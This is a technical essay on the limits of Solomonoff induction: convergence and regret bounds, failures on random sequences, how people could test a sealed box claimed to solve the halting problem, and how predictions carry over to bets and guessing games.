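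$$y \ln\frac{y}{z} + (1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-z} \;\ge\; 2(y-z)^2.$$

The inequality on the right is standard. For example, when y = 0.5 and z = 0.77, the left side is 0.172 and the right side is 0.146. So twice the expected total squared error is at most $\ln(1/w)$, and dividing by two gives the theorem. The argument still holds despite M's lost probability, because that loss can only make the relative entropy larger.

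An infinite sum of squares is finite only if its terms approach zero, so M's predictions converge to $\mu$'s with probability 1.

The theorem limits an average, so the error on an unlucky sequence might exceed the limit. Hutter and Muchnik show that a large excess is very unlikely. They measure the error in each round by the Hellinger distance, which adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. The expected total is again at most $\ln(1/w)$, or 693 for a 1,000-bit source, and the probability that the total exceeds this limit by $c$ or more is at most $e^{-c/2}$. For an excess of 20 or more, that probability is less than 1 in 20,000.

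In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff (2003) states the theorem for his rescaled version of M. Rescaling raises the probability of whichever outcome occurs, so it never increases the log loss. Solomonoff points out that it can make the bound on the squared error much smaller.

### Optimal or reliable

Sterkenburg calls a predictor universally reliable if its probabilities converge to the true ones for every computable measure that might generate the data, and universally optimal if it does about as well as every computable predictor on any data. M has both properties. The proof above derives reliability from optimality by averaging, under the added assumption that the source is computable.

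The case for M's reliability depends on reading Solomonoff's assumption as a claim about the world, and the case for its optimality depends on reading it as a claim about methods. If H is the hypothesis that no program could reproduce or even describe the source, H contradicts the premise of the convergence theorem. The regret bound holds whether or not H is true, but it guarantees less than the convergence theorem does, because M may predict the data badly if every program does.

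Sterkenburg compares this retreat from reliability to optimality with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show in advance that induction will work, since the world might produce a sequence on which it fails. But one might still show that induction succeeds if any method does, and then someone who wants to predict loses nothing by using it. Reichenbach's candidate was the "straight rule", which estimates the long-run share of 1s by their share so far. It succeeds whenever a long-run share exists.

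Sterkenburg reports that this defence ultimately did not convince people. One shortcoming appears when the rule is applied to the sequence 010101… The estimated share of 1s correctly tends to 1/2, but someone who uses 1/2 as the probability for each next bit incurs a log loss of one bit per round forever, even though the sequence is completely predictable. The regret bound compares M with every computable way of predicting the next bit, so M can't keep missing the alternation. In this respect the bound is a much better version of Reichenbach's idea. But M is uncomputable, so a computable reasoner can't follow it.

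### Bad predictions at unknown times

Both guarantees apply to totals across rounds. A regret of 100 bits could come from 0.01 bits in each of 10,000 rounds, or from a single round in which M gives the actual outcome a probability $2^{100}$ times smaller than the program does. Neither theorem rules out the second case or lets us predict when it might happen. In the toy example, the mixture predicted badly in the third round. If the coin had kept landing on 1 for longer, the bad prediction would have come later, when the mixture gave even more weight to the wrong hypothesis.

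Solomonoff describes such a case, in which people ask a prediction system about algebra until its errors are small and then suddenly switch to linguistics. Nobody would expect the errors to stay small. The theorem allows for this because a source that can answer questions on both subjects has a longer description than one that can answer only algebra questions, so the permitted total error was larger all along. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it means that a long run of good predictions doesn't show the user that most of the permitted error has been used up.

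The finite total does not imply that the error in individual bits shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of bits so far, because the errors need not shrink steadily. Solomonoff concludes that it does, and a textbook makes the same inference, which Hutter (2003) rejects in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*. For example, suppose the expected squared error is $1/k^2$ in round $2^k$ (rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on) and zero in all the others. The total is only about 1.64, but the error in round 1,024 is 0.01, about ten times as large as 1/n, and in round 1,048,576 it is more than 2,600 times as large. The errors still tend to zero, but they exceed 1/n infinitely often.

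Without the assumption of a computable source, M may fail to converge on a sequence even when some predictor in the mixture does, as Sterkenburg notes. A predictor converges if its probability for the correct next bit tends to 1. The regret bound doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a program gives the correct bit a probability of $t/(t+1)$ in round t. Its predictions converge, but so slowly that its total loss after n rounds is $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, which grows without limit. Now suppose a second predictor is certain of the correct bit in every round except rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it gives that bit a probability of 1/2. It loses one bit in each of those rounds, so its total loss is never more than the program's. The second predictor therefore never has positive regret relative to the program, even though it doesn't converge.

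### When the constant is larger than the data

The bound is most useful when the program is short compared with the data. Suppose the program for H is a million bits long and the data are only 10,000 bits. The bound then limits M's loss to a million bits more than the program's. This limit is useless because M already does nearly as well as a fair coin, which loses only 10,000 bits. Even if the program predicted every bit perfectly, M could still be predicting no better than chance at the end of the data.

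This is a concern for the construction that models an agent by running a copy of it. Unless a shorter program gives the same predictions, the description has to include everything the agent knows, which for a human could be enormous. The human starts with all that knowledge, whereas M has to learn whatever parts of it help predict the data. Giving M the human's past observations first could reduce the gap, but the comparison would then start at the first of those observations. The constant also depends on the reference machine.

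The claim that M predicts as well as any computable agent is about the long run, which may be longer than the agent's lifetime. On any timescale, the agent's total advantage over M is finite, and believing in something uncomputable can add to it only through the length of the program that makes the predictions.

### Random sequences on which M never settles

Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. Every individual infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero, so the theorem doesn't settle whether M converges on any particular one. A more satisfying result would be that M converges on every sequence that looks typical of $\mu$.

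The standard way to make "typical" precise is Martin-Löf randomness. A sequence is random for $\mu$ if it passes every statistical test that a program could carry out. Levin found an equivalent condition, that $M(x) \le c\,\mu(x)$ for some constant c and every beginning x of the sequence. On such a sequence, M's total log loss is never more than a fixed number of bits lower than $\mu$'s and, by dominance, never more than a fixed number higher.

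The two totals always stay within a fixed distance of each other, but this alone does not prove that the predictions converge. A standard textbook stated convergence as a theorem, and Hutter found a gap in the proof in 2003. The proof assumed that the ratio $M(x)/\mu(x)$ approaches a limit because it is bounded, but a bounded ratio can also go up and down forever. Hutter offered a prize of 128 euros for a solution.

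Hutter and Muchnik then showed that convergence can fail even when $\mu$ is a fair coin. They build a sequence α one bit at a time. The n-th bit is 0 if that keeps M's probability for the first n bits at or below $2^{-n}$, and otherwise it is 1. At least one of the two choices always meets this bound, because M's probabilities for the two continuations add up to at most $2^{-(n-1)}$ and so can't both exceed $2^{-n}$. M therefore never assigns the first n bits of α a higher probability than the coin does, so α is random.

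The next step is to define a semimeasure ν that spreads the coin's probabilities over the sequences that come before α in dictionary order and gives nothing to those that come after it. A program can approximate α through guesses that only move later in dictionary order, so it can approximate ν from below, and ν belongs in the mixture. Whenever the next bit of α is 0, every sequence that matches α up to that point but has a 1 next comes after α, so ν gives the 0 a probability of 1. Hutter and Muchnik mix eight parts of ν with one part of M. The result dominates everything that M dominates, so it is an equally legitimate universal predictor. But in a fixed share of rounds it gives the next bit of α a probability of at least 2/3, whereas the coin gives it 1/2.

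That left open whether a better choice of weights would avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, proved that it would not. For every universal mixture M, there is a sequence α, random for the fair coin, on which M's predictions fail to converge to 1/2. Their proof supposes that the predictions converge to 1/2 on α and uses this to describe long stretches of α in fewer bits than they contain, which is impossible for a random sequence. They also found that, in infinitely many rounds on α, M's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1 by at least a fixed amount.

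*Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends these failures from the fair coin to any computable measure whose next-step probabilities all stay at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1, such as a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time. For each such measure, some universal semimeasure fails to converge on at least one random sequence. Every universal mixture also fails on at least one random sequence if the probabilities of both possible outcomes must converge, not only the probability of the outcome that occurs.

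Hutter and Muchnik construct a lower semicomputable semimeasure, W, that converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences because it leaves out most of the badly behaved semimeasures. W still includes every computable measure, so it has a regret bound against every computable predictor, but the weights may be far smaller and the constants correspondingly larger. Lattimore and Hutter add that nobody knows how fast W converges.

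Saarinen observes that α looks adversarial, since its definition refers to M's own probabilities at every step, although α is a typical random sequence by the usual standard. The probability that a fair coin produces a sequence on which M fails to converge is zero, and no ordinary program can produce one, though a program with a halting oracle could. Lattimore and Hutter cite a result that M converges on every sequence that passes even the randomness tests that use a halting oracle. The regret bound holds for every sequence, including α. M's probabilities on α may swing above and below 1/2 forever, but M never falls more than a fixed number of bits behind a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2.

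## Testing the model on a box said to solve the halting problem

A halting oracle is an awkward case for the program model because no program can do what it does. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines aliens who come to Earth and explain that some of the laws of physics are uncomputable. They claim to make sealed boxes that correctly determine whether any given program halts, answering one question per hour. They give away a sample and offer to sell more, but nobody may open a box. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong with it, and many people want to buy one. But the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. Its prior over programs gives halting oracles a probability of zero, so it concludes that the sample has answered correctly by chance.

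Dai concluded that such a prior doesn't fully capture what people mean by induction, because people would come to believe in the oracle if they saw enough evidence. A prior over more powerful machines would have the same problem with more powerful boxes. Dai wasn't sure whether the formalism or the intuition was at fault.

The idea of a box that solves the halting problem goes back at least to 1958, when the logician Martin Davis asked how anyone could exclude the possibility that extraterrestrial visitors might one day present one. *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil, 2007) quotes this question at the start of its study of how to test such a device. In *Crystal Ball Theory* (Friedman, 2004), the device is a lead-shielded ball in the Nevada desert with a keyboard attached, and any attempt to break the shield destroys the contents. The seal matters in all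 these stories because it prevents people from checking the device by reading its code, as they could with an ordinary computer, and leaves them with only their questions and its answers.

The AI's premise is roughly right, because M's probability for a record of correct answers falls towards zero as the record grows. But every finite record has a positive probability, and "pure chance" is a poor explanation of that probability.

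### Which answers people can check

Suppose the box outputs "halts" for some program. Running the program may confirm this, but if it is still running after a year, either the answer is wrong or the program needs more time. If the box outputs "never halts", the answer is refuted if the program stops, but no amount of waiting can confirm it.

Proofs can confirm some of the box's "never halts" answers, such as the one for a program that only prints 1s in a loop. But no computable proof system can prove every true claim of this kind, because we could then solve the halting problem by running each program while searching for a proof that it never halts. Leitsch and colleagues add that there is no computable limit on the length of proofs, even when every true claim has a proof. If an undecidable problem had such a limit, a program could settle any question by checking all the proofs up to that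 length. So the box can't attach a checkable proof to each of its "never halts" answers.

A box that also gave the number of steps each halting program takes would be easier to test. People could run the program for that many steps to check that it stops. They would discover a wrong "never halts" answer by running the program until it stopped. A computable tester with unlimited time would therefore reject a box that gave any wrong answer, and would never reject a correct box, even though it couldn't work out the answers in advance.

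This is an example of a more general result. *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* (Kelly and Schulte, 1995) shows that a program can sometimes refute a theory with certainty even though no program can derive the theory's predictions. "With certainty" means that the program eventually rejects the theory if it is false and never rejects it if it is true, however the data come in. The result needs infinitely many possible observations at each stage, which step counts provide. If there are only finitely many, and the theory makes a definite prediction at every stage, a program can refute it with certainty only if a program can also derive its predictions. A box that answers only yes or no gives finitely many possible observations, so no program is sure to catch every faulty box without ever rejecting a correct one. Displaying the step count one digit at a time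 doesn't help, because a faulty box could keep printing digits forever.

A weaker test is still possible for the yes-or-no box. A tester asks it about every program in turn, runs all the programs side by side, and keeps a current verdict. The verdict is normally "faulty", but it switches briefly to "undecided" whenever the oldest unconfirmed "halts" answer is confirmed. If a "never halts" answer turns out to be wrong, the verdict stays at "faulty" for good. With a true oracle, the confirmations never end, so the verdict keeps switching. If some "halts" answer is wrong, it eventually becomes the oldest unconfirmed one, and the verdict then stays at "faulty". Kelly and Schulte call this refutation in the limit. The test is not much use to a buyer, who can't tell whether the verdict has settled or is about to change.

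### A box that is merely very powerful

Hal Finney replied to Dai two days later, worried that people can only use tests they can finish. Finney (2005), in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, asks what would happen if the aliens had a fast method for all the problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, as with a sudoku. Problems that are quick to solve form the class P, and whether the two classes are the same was a famous unsolved question when Finney wrote. Suppose they are the same, and the box uses such a method. If people ask a question they have already answered, the box only needs more computing power than they have. If they ask one they haven't answered but can check the solution, the question is in NP and the box passes again. Finney found this much less philosophically challenging to imagine than a true oracle.

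Finney wanted a harder test and suggested the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Nobody knew a quick way to check that a route was the shortest.

Dai replied with two suggestions. The first was to choose a route and then generate a random map on which that route is known to be the shortest. The second was to use the box to search for a proof that P equals NP, or that it doesn't.

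Building the problem around its answer makes the box's route checkable, but Finney's impostor would also pass. Whether there is a route shorter than 1,000 km is a question in NP, because anyone can add up the length of a proposed route. A fast NP solver can therefore find the shortest length by testing one length after another, halving the range each time, and then find a route of that length. A more promising test is to ask the box whether a program that searches for a proof ever halts. People could then extract the proof bit by bit with further questions and check it themselves. If it proved that P and NP differ, the aliens could not have put a fast general method for NP problems in the box, though the box might still contain something fast enough for every question people can pose.

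Some tests go beyond NP. Leitsch and colleagues describe one for checking a box's answer that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The tester secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and asks the box which network it came from. A powerful enough box always gets this right if the networks differ, but if they are the same it can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Similar dialogues exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (the class PSPACE, which most researchers believe is much larger than NP).

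In the discussion *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, one participant said that aliens who had solved chess could convince people of it through a dialogue without revealing the solution, and thought it would be somewhat surprising if aliens with a halting oracle couldn't do the same. Another explained that they couldn't, because the tester's side of the dialogue is a finite computation, and a longer finite computation can go through every possible exchange and find the answers most likely to satisfy the tester. Passing any finite test is therefore evidence only that a sealed box can do a great deal of computing.

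### What the update looks like in numbers

Suppose the data contain two bits for each question: the box's answer, and later the result of a check that people managed to complete. Two programs predict these data. The coin program gives probability 1/2 to every bit and starts with a weight of $2^{-20}$. The copying program can't predict the box, so it gives 1/2 to each answer too, but it then predicts with certainty that the check will agree with the answer. It is longer, so it starts with a weight of $2^{-200}$.

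Both programs lose one bit on each answer. When a check agrees, the coin program loses another bit and the copying program loses nothing, so the copying program's weight doubles relative to its rival's. It starts out behind by a factor of $2^{180}$ and draws level after 180 confirmed answers. With only these two programs in the mixture, the predictions are:

| Checks that have agreed | Copying program's share of the weight | Probability that the next check agrees |
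|---|---|---|
| 0 | less than $10^{-54}$ | 0.5 |
| 170 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| 175 | 0.03 | 0.515 |
| 180 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 185 | 0.97 | 0.985 |
| 190 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |

At one question an hour, the sample box could supply 180 answers in a little over a week, though the checks would take longer. A copying program that gives agreement a probability of 0.99 instead of 1 would need 183 answers. Each disagreement would lower its weight by 6.6 bits instead of ruling it out.

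So a mixture's predictions can come to rely on the box even if no program in the mixture predicts the box's answers. Neither of these programs contains the claim that the box is an oracle.

M contains many other programs, and some of them predict better than both the coin program and the copying program. One runs each program in question for up to K steps, where K is some enormous number. It predicts "halts" if the program stops within K steps and "never halts" if it doesn't, and it predicts that the check will agree. If K is large enough for all the questions so far, it loses nothing on either bit, so it gains two bits per question on the coin program and one on the copying program. With a weight of $2^{-300}$, it overtakes the copying program after 100 questions and the coin program after 140, so the copying program never takes the lead.

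The AI in Dai's story overlooked programs like this one. M would give most of its weight to programs that compute the box's answers, rather than to ones in which the box succeeds by chance.

### Computable impostors

The K-step program also describes a box that somebody could, in principle, build. The box would be right about every program that halts within K steps and wrong about every program that takes longer to halt.

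Chow (2004), in *Re: Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, proposes an easier fraud. A second group of extraterrestrials arrives and warns that the first are charlatans who have been following human mathematics and have stored in their box every answer that people are able to verify. They recommend their own product, a conventional computer $10^{100}$ times more powerful than any on Earth. Chow was responding to Friedman's discussion of a question from Davis. Davis believed a small program could be written that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is false. In *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, he asks whether a "doesn't halt" from the box would prove the conjecture to anyone's satisfaction. Friedman thought that suitable experiments on the sealed box could make its answer more convincing than anything in science outside mathematics, though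 less convincing than one would hope. Chow didn't directly disagree, but thought this had little to do with oracles, since mathematicians already have evidence of this kind, such as when a number passes many random tests for being prime.

No finite amount of evidence can logically separate the impostors from a true oracle. For any finite list of questions with correct answers, let K be the longest running time among the listed programs that halt. A K-step box gives the same answers to every question on the list.

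Evidence can still shift someone's opinion. Suppose a person gives a true oracle a probability of 0.001 and spreads the other 0.999 over K-step boxes with different values of K. Harder questions rule out the smaller values. Once the tests have eliminated all but a millionth of the K-step boxes' probability, the person should be 99.9% sure that the box is an oracle. This works only because the person gave the oracle a probability above zero and gave little to K-step boxes that the tests couldn't rule out. The evidence never favours the oracle over a box with a large enough K, because the two predict the same answers.

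Testers can also use programs that would take too long to run but are known to halt. One example is a program that counts to $10^{10^{100}}$ and stops, which would expose a box that can only run programs for $10^{100}$ steps. A more sophisticated fake might search for proofs instead, and answer "halts" if some formal system S contains a proof of this shorter than some limit. To expose it, a tester can write a program P that checks every proof in S shorter than the limit, runs forever if it finds one that P halts, and stops otherwise. If everything S proves is true, there is no such proof, because it would make P run forever and so be false. P therefore stops, and the box gets it wrong. But the tester has to guess S, and a box that used a stronger system would pass.

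Taranovsky argues in *On Hypercomputation* that people can verify a box that answers halting questions about programs up to a certain length. To verify a full oracle, they would have to know that it keeps working on questions with more symbols than there are atoms in the universe.

The seal also rules out evidence from a theory of how the box works. *Church-Turing hypothesis* (Vorobey, 1998) continues an exchange in which Joe Shipman suggested that people could prove a device to be a halting oracle within a mathematical theory of physics, just as they prove that an ordinary computer works. Vorobey objected that, for an ordinary computer, people prove the correctness of an algorithm, which is independent of any physical device. An oracle has no such algorithm. Even if Vorobey is right about proof, a well-tested theory would give people reasons to trust the box that don't come from its answers.

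A short program can imitate a halting oracle on a long finite list of questions. Suppose a true oracle answers questions about the first million programs on some standard list, and exactly h of them halt. A program that contains the number h can run all million in parallel until h have stopped, then answer "never halts" for the rest. No general method finds h, but h is a specific number, so some program in M's mixture contains it. Writing h down takes about 20 bits, plus a few more for the length of the list and a fixed number for the instructions. By the regret bound, M's total loss on the million answers is at most roughly that sum. For a billion answers, h takes about 30 bits. M therefore predicts nearly all of a true oracle's answers well when the questions come in a standard order, even though it assigns probability zero to the infinite record of answers.

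### A signal that carries Chaitin's constant

Halting answers are predictable because they overlap so much: 20 bits are enough to generate a million of them. Chaitin's constant, written Ω, contains the same information with the overlap squeezed out. It is the probability that a universal machine halts when fair coin tosses supply its program:

$$\Omega = \sum_{p\ \text{halts}} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The programs form a prefix-free code, so the sum is at most 1. Its value depends on the machine. For example, a toy machine might have four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111, of which only 10 and 111 halt. Then Ω is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, or 0.011 in binary. Someone who knows this value can run all four programs and wait. Once 10 and 111 have halted, the total has reached 3/8, so the other two will never halt.

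On a universal machine, the first n bits of Ω are enough to work out which programs of up to n bits halt. The method is to run all programs side by side, adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ whenever a program p halts, until the total reaches the number given by those n bits. Any program of up to n bits that is still running will never halt, because halting would add at least $2^{-n}$ and push the total above Ω. Leitsch and colleagues cite a program of 3,484 bits, for one particular machine, that would decide Goldbach's conjecture. The first 3,484 bits of that machine's Ω would therefore be enough to settle the conjecture, given an enormous amount of time. However, no program much shorter than n bits can print the first n bits of Ω, so programs cannot distinguish them from coin tosses.

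Christopher King imagined someone who believes that an object in the solar system is emitting the digits of Ω. The believer has calculated the first two decimal digits, and they match the object's output. A match that good would happen by chance one time in a hundred, so it provides about 6.6 bits of evidence. The believer is computable and so can't predict the later digits, and M easily does as well on them. But the believer can use the digits to predict which theorems mathematicians will prove. King argued that M would learn to do this too.

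A reader objected that M would treat the digits' striking predictive success so far as a coincidence with no bearing on the future. King answered that some program predicts the signal as random and uses it as an oracle for everything else, and that M needs only finite evidence to converge to that program's strategy. The reader still doubted that this would matter much in practice, since no physical machine runs forever. King then offered a simpler case, in which two objects emit the same digits of Ω and M learns that they match.

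The same disagreement came up in *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, with a sheet of paper in place of the signal. The aliens sell a sheet that they say lists the first thousand bits of Ω, and over generations people verify a few of them. One participant claimed that M would always give the next bit a 50% chance of being correct, because Ω is random, while people would grow more confident. This overlooks the copying program, a short program that can read the next bit off the sheet if the sheet is part of the data.

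### Why the regret bound doesn't settle it

King's conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the regret bound alone. Merging the two signals into one stream gives the signal with paired bits again. After a million pairs, the short program for that signal has lost a million bits, and M has lost at most 300 more than that. King would be right if M lost exactly one bit on every first bit, because it could then have lost only 300 bits on all the second bits combined.

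But the bound applies to the total for the first and second bits together. If the first bits can be anything, M might save 0.1 bits on each of them compared with a coin, or 100,000 bits altogether. The bound would then allow it to lose 100,300 bits on the second bits. In 100,000 of the pairs, it could give the correct copy a probability of only 1/2. When the first bits come from Ω, M's total can't fall more than a fixed number of bits below the program's, but M could still keep gaining on the first bits and losing on the second.

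The regret bound covers only predictors in the mixture, so it may not apply to a hybrid that uses M's own probabilities for the first bits and copies those bits to predict the second. If it did apply, it would limit M's loss on the second bits to a constant, because the hybrid loses as much as M on the first bits and nothing on the second. The hybrid may not be in the mixture because M's next-step probabilities are ratios, which a program can approximate only by guesses that may go both up and down.

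*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) settled the question, which experts had failed to answer for six years. Take a computable rule that, given any finite string of bits, either predicts the next bit or makes no prediction. Suppose that on some infinite sequence the rule predicts infinitely many bits, all correctly. Then the probability that M assigns to those bits converges to 1, provided that M is rescaled in the way Solomonoff preferred. The other bits can be anything, including the output of an uncomputable process.

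The proof considers programs that print the sequence correctly up to some point and then print a wrong bit at a place where the rule specifies the bit. Since the rule is computable, one can find the first place where a program's output contradicts it and cut the output off there. This gives a program that prints a finite string with a definite end, like the programs that define Kolmogorov complexity. All the programs that go wrong after the run x therefore have a combined weight of at most a constant times $2^{-K(x)}$. By a theorem of Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, $2^{-K(x)}$ becomes negligible compared with M(x) along every infinite sequence. Roughly, a program needs more bits to go wrong at one particular place than to continue the sequence.

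Without rescaling, the theorem fails, and M may never become sure of simple copying, as with the merged stream of actions and outcomes. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence of matching pairs where the probability missing from the correct bit belongs to programs that print everything up to the first bit of a pair and then print nothing more. These programs keep regaining a substantial share of the weight. M's probability for the correct bit stays above some fixed positive number, and the wrong bit's probability becomes negligible beside it. Someone who bets on the more probable bit will therefore make only finitely many mistakes on the second bits, with or without rescaling.

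So King is right about the two identical signals if M is rescaled, and nearly right if it isn't. The rule for predicting theorems from Ω waits until the running total reaches the number given by the signal, so it would wait forever if the signal were false and the number too high. The theorem above requires a rule that always finishes, but Lattimore and colleagues also prove a version for rules that are only sure to finish on the sequence that actually occurs. If the signal really is Ω, this rule qualifies, and the rescaled M learns to use it.

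They suspect that the theorem fails for rules that can get stuck on the true sequence. One such rule runs each program in a list and predicts "halts" if the program stops. The rule is right whenever it answers, but it runs forever on programs that don't halt. Making it abstain on exactly those programs would require solving the halting problem.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. The figure of 180 confirmed answers comes from a comparison of only two programs, and Lattimore and colleagues conjectured a similar limit for M as a whole but did not prove it. Another predictor has a better guarantee for signals that are random in Martin-Löf's sense, as Ω is. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) proposes predicting with whichever computable measure best explains the data so far, and shows that the total squared error is then finite on every such sequence.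 This result covers the two identical signals, which are random with respect to the measure that describes tossing a coin and repeating each result.

A box that is right only 90% of the time is harder to handle, because the theorem requires a rule that is never wrong. Lattimore and colleagues left open what happens when the pattern is itself probabilistic. *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* poses a simple version of this problem: if fair coin tosses alternate with bits chosen by an uncomputable adversary, do M's probabilities for the coin tosses converge to 1/2?

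### Predicting as if the box were an oracle, and believing that it is

Readers of *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* argued about whether M would count as recognising the box as an oracle if it learned to use it. One wrote that a prior over programs would leave an agent in an uncomputable universe "screwed forever", but later withdrew this after noticing that the programs generate observations and not universes. Others said that an agent which had learned to trust the box's answers would believe in it in any sense that mattered. Dai maintained only the narrower claim that a human can predict better than M whether "this black box is a halting-problem oracle", although this isn't technically a prediction of sensory experience.

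Another objection was that M would only predict what the human says. It would correctly predict the human's announcement that the box is an oracle, while its other predictions still implied that the human was wrong. But the human's way of forecasting is also in the mixture, so if the human is usually right that the next check will agree with the box, M will come to assign high probability to agreement too.

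What remains of Dai's claim concerns answers that nobody will ever check. Suppose people verify 20 of the thousand bits on the aliens' sheet and have no hope of verifying the rest. There is a fact about whether the 900th bit is correct. A person who trusts the sheet has an opinion about it, and if the aliens are honest the opinion is true. The participant who came up with the sheet asked whether people wouldn't then have a more accurate belief than M, even if they couldn't turn it into winning bets. The reply was that M has no beliefs about the external universe at all, only about future observations. This seems right, and it concedes Dai's point. M has no probability for "the 900th bit is correct" unless somebody is going to report on it. (Whether such a belief could help someone choose better is a separate question, which depends on the bets on offer.)

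It is less clear that the human's belief is better supported. Nothing in the data favours a true oracle over a K-step impostor with a large enough K. People prefer the oracle because "it is right about every program" is shorter than "it is right about every program that halts within K steps", with a huge number in place of K. M has no program for the shorter statement, so it needs larger values of K as the questions get harder, which takes about ten more bits for every thousandfold increase in the number of questions. The human doesn't need these extra bits to state the hypothesis, but can't avoid them when predicting the box, because someone who is certain that it is an oracle still has to wait for its next answer.

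## Checking the model when predictions guide bets and choices

People usually predict in order to choose, but a choice can reflect very little of the information in a probability. Someone who has to call heads or tails will call heads whether its probability is 51% or 99%. A guarantee about log loss may therefore not carry over to choices. Three games show when it does carry over. In each game, a computable player and a Solomonoff inductor face the same stream of bits, which may be uncomputable.

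- In the scoring game, both state a probability for the next bit in every round and incur log loss.
- In the purse game, both start with one dollar and may stake any part of their purse on 0 or 1 in every round, at even odds.
- In the guessing game, both call out 0 or 1 in every round. A right call wins a dollar, a wrong one loses a dollar, and debts are allowed.

### Scores and purses

The regret bound limits how far a player can get ahead of Solomonoff induction in the scoring game. If the program for the player's predictions has a weight of $2^{-10}$, the lead never exceeds ten bits.

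The purse game is equivalent to the scoring game. Suppose a player starts with one dollar, thinks the next bit is 1 with probability p, and stakes the fraction 2p − 1 of the purse on 1 (or 1 − 2p on 0, if p is below a half). The bet multiplies the purse by 2p if the bit is 1 and by 2(1 − p) if it is 0. After n rounds the purse is therefore $2^n\mu(x)$, where μ(x) is the player's probability for the whole sequence x. A player who thinks a coin lands heads two thirds of the time stakes a third of the purse on heads at every toss. On the sequence heads, heads, tails, heads, tails, this player ends up with 32 × 8/243, or about 1.05 dollars. A player who uses Laplace's rule ends up with 32/60, or about 53 cents.

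Every way of staking corresponds to some p, so every computable player's purse has this form for some computable measure. An inductor that stakes in the same way has at least $2^n M(x)$, and dominance gives

$$2^n M(x) \;\ge\; w\, 2^n \mu(x).$$

If the player's program has a weight of $2^{-10}$, the player never has more than 1,024 times as much money as the inductor. We can picture the inductor splitting its dollar among all the programs in proportion to their weights and letting each one bet with its own share. The share of a program with weight $w$ is then always worth $w$ times what that program would have if it had started with a whole dollar, and the other shares can't fall below zero.

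This guarantee depends on how the inductor turns probabilities into stakes. If it bet to maximise its expected money after each round, it would stake everything on the more likely bit and lose all its money on the first wrong bet. A cautious computable player would then be ahead by an infinite factor, even though the inductor's probabilities were just as good.

### A sequence that always contradicts the inductor

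Dai proposed the guessing game in June 2009 as one that a computable player can win. The inductor calls whichever bit M favours. If every bit of the sequence is the opposite of the inductor's call, the inductor loses a dollar every round and is $10,000 in debt after 10,000 rounds.

Two very simple players, one who always calls 0 and one who always calls 1, both pull ahead of the inductor without limit. Whenever one of them loses a dollar the other wins one, so at any moment at least one of them is not in debt. The player who always calls 0 gains two dollars on the inductor whenever a 0 appears, and the 0s never stop appearing. If they did, the sequence would be all 1s from some point on, some program could print it, and M would come to favour 1, which would make the next bit a 0.

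By the standard of log loss, the inductor has done nothing badly wrong. Let $\delta_t$ be the amount by which M's probability for the actual bit falls short of 1/2 in round t. M's loss in that round is $1 - \log_2(1-2\delta_t)$ bits, which is at least $1 + 2\delta_t/\ln 2$, whereas a fair coin loses exactly one bit. If the fair coin's program has a weight of $2^{-10}$, M can lose at most ten bits more than the coin over the whole game, so

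$$\sum_{t} \delta_t \;\le\; 5\ln 2 \;\approx\; 3.5.$$

M's probabilities therefore approach 1/2, as Yudkowsky expected when Dai described the sequence. If M's two probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, they give the favoured call an expected payoff $2\delta_t$ dollars higher than that of a coin toss. These expected gains total less than seven dollars over the infinite game, but the inductor loses a dollar in every round by making the favoured call.

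The guessing game magnifies extremely small differences in probability and doesn't let anyone answer "I don't know". Some object to this, but many real decisions don't allow that answer either.

### Are such worlds contrived?

Yudkowsky compared the sequence to a series of doors hiding ladies and tigers, arranged so that one particular decision process always opens the door to a tiger. Almost any other process would do better, including "always choose the door on the right". He asked whether M loses without limit only against an adversary cleverer than itself, or also in some more natural case.

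If the data come from a computable source, good predictions do lead to good choices. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, proves this for any losses between 0 and 1 per round. Let $L_\mu$ be the expected total loss of someone who knows the true probabilities and makes the best choice in each round, and $L_M$ that of someone who does the same with M's probabilities. Then

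$$\sqrt{L_M} \;\le\; \sqrt{L_\mu} + \sqrt{2\ln(1/w)}.$$

If the source has a weight of $2^{-10}$ and the informed player expects 2,500 wrong calls, the inductor expects fewer than 2,890.

An uncomputable source needn't harm M's predictions either. If a coin's bias is an uncomputable number near 0.75, Laplace's rule loses on average only about 5.8 bits more over 10,000 tosses than someone who knows the exact bias, and M loses at most a constant more than Laplace's rule. Hutter concludes that M predicts well in any world where some computable predictor does. This conclusion doesn't cover the contradicting sequence, because every program does about as badly on it as a fair coin.

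This makes Dai's example much less worrying, but it doesn't show that such sequences are rare. That claim would require a probability for each kind of uncomputable world, which M doesn't provide.

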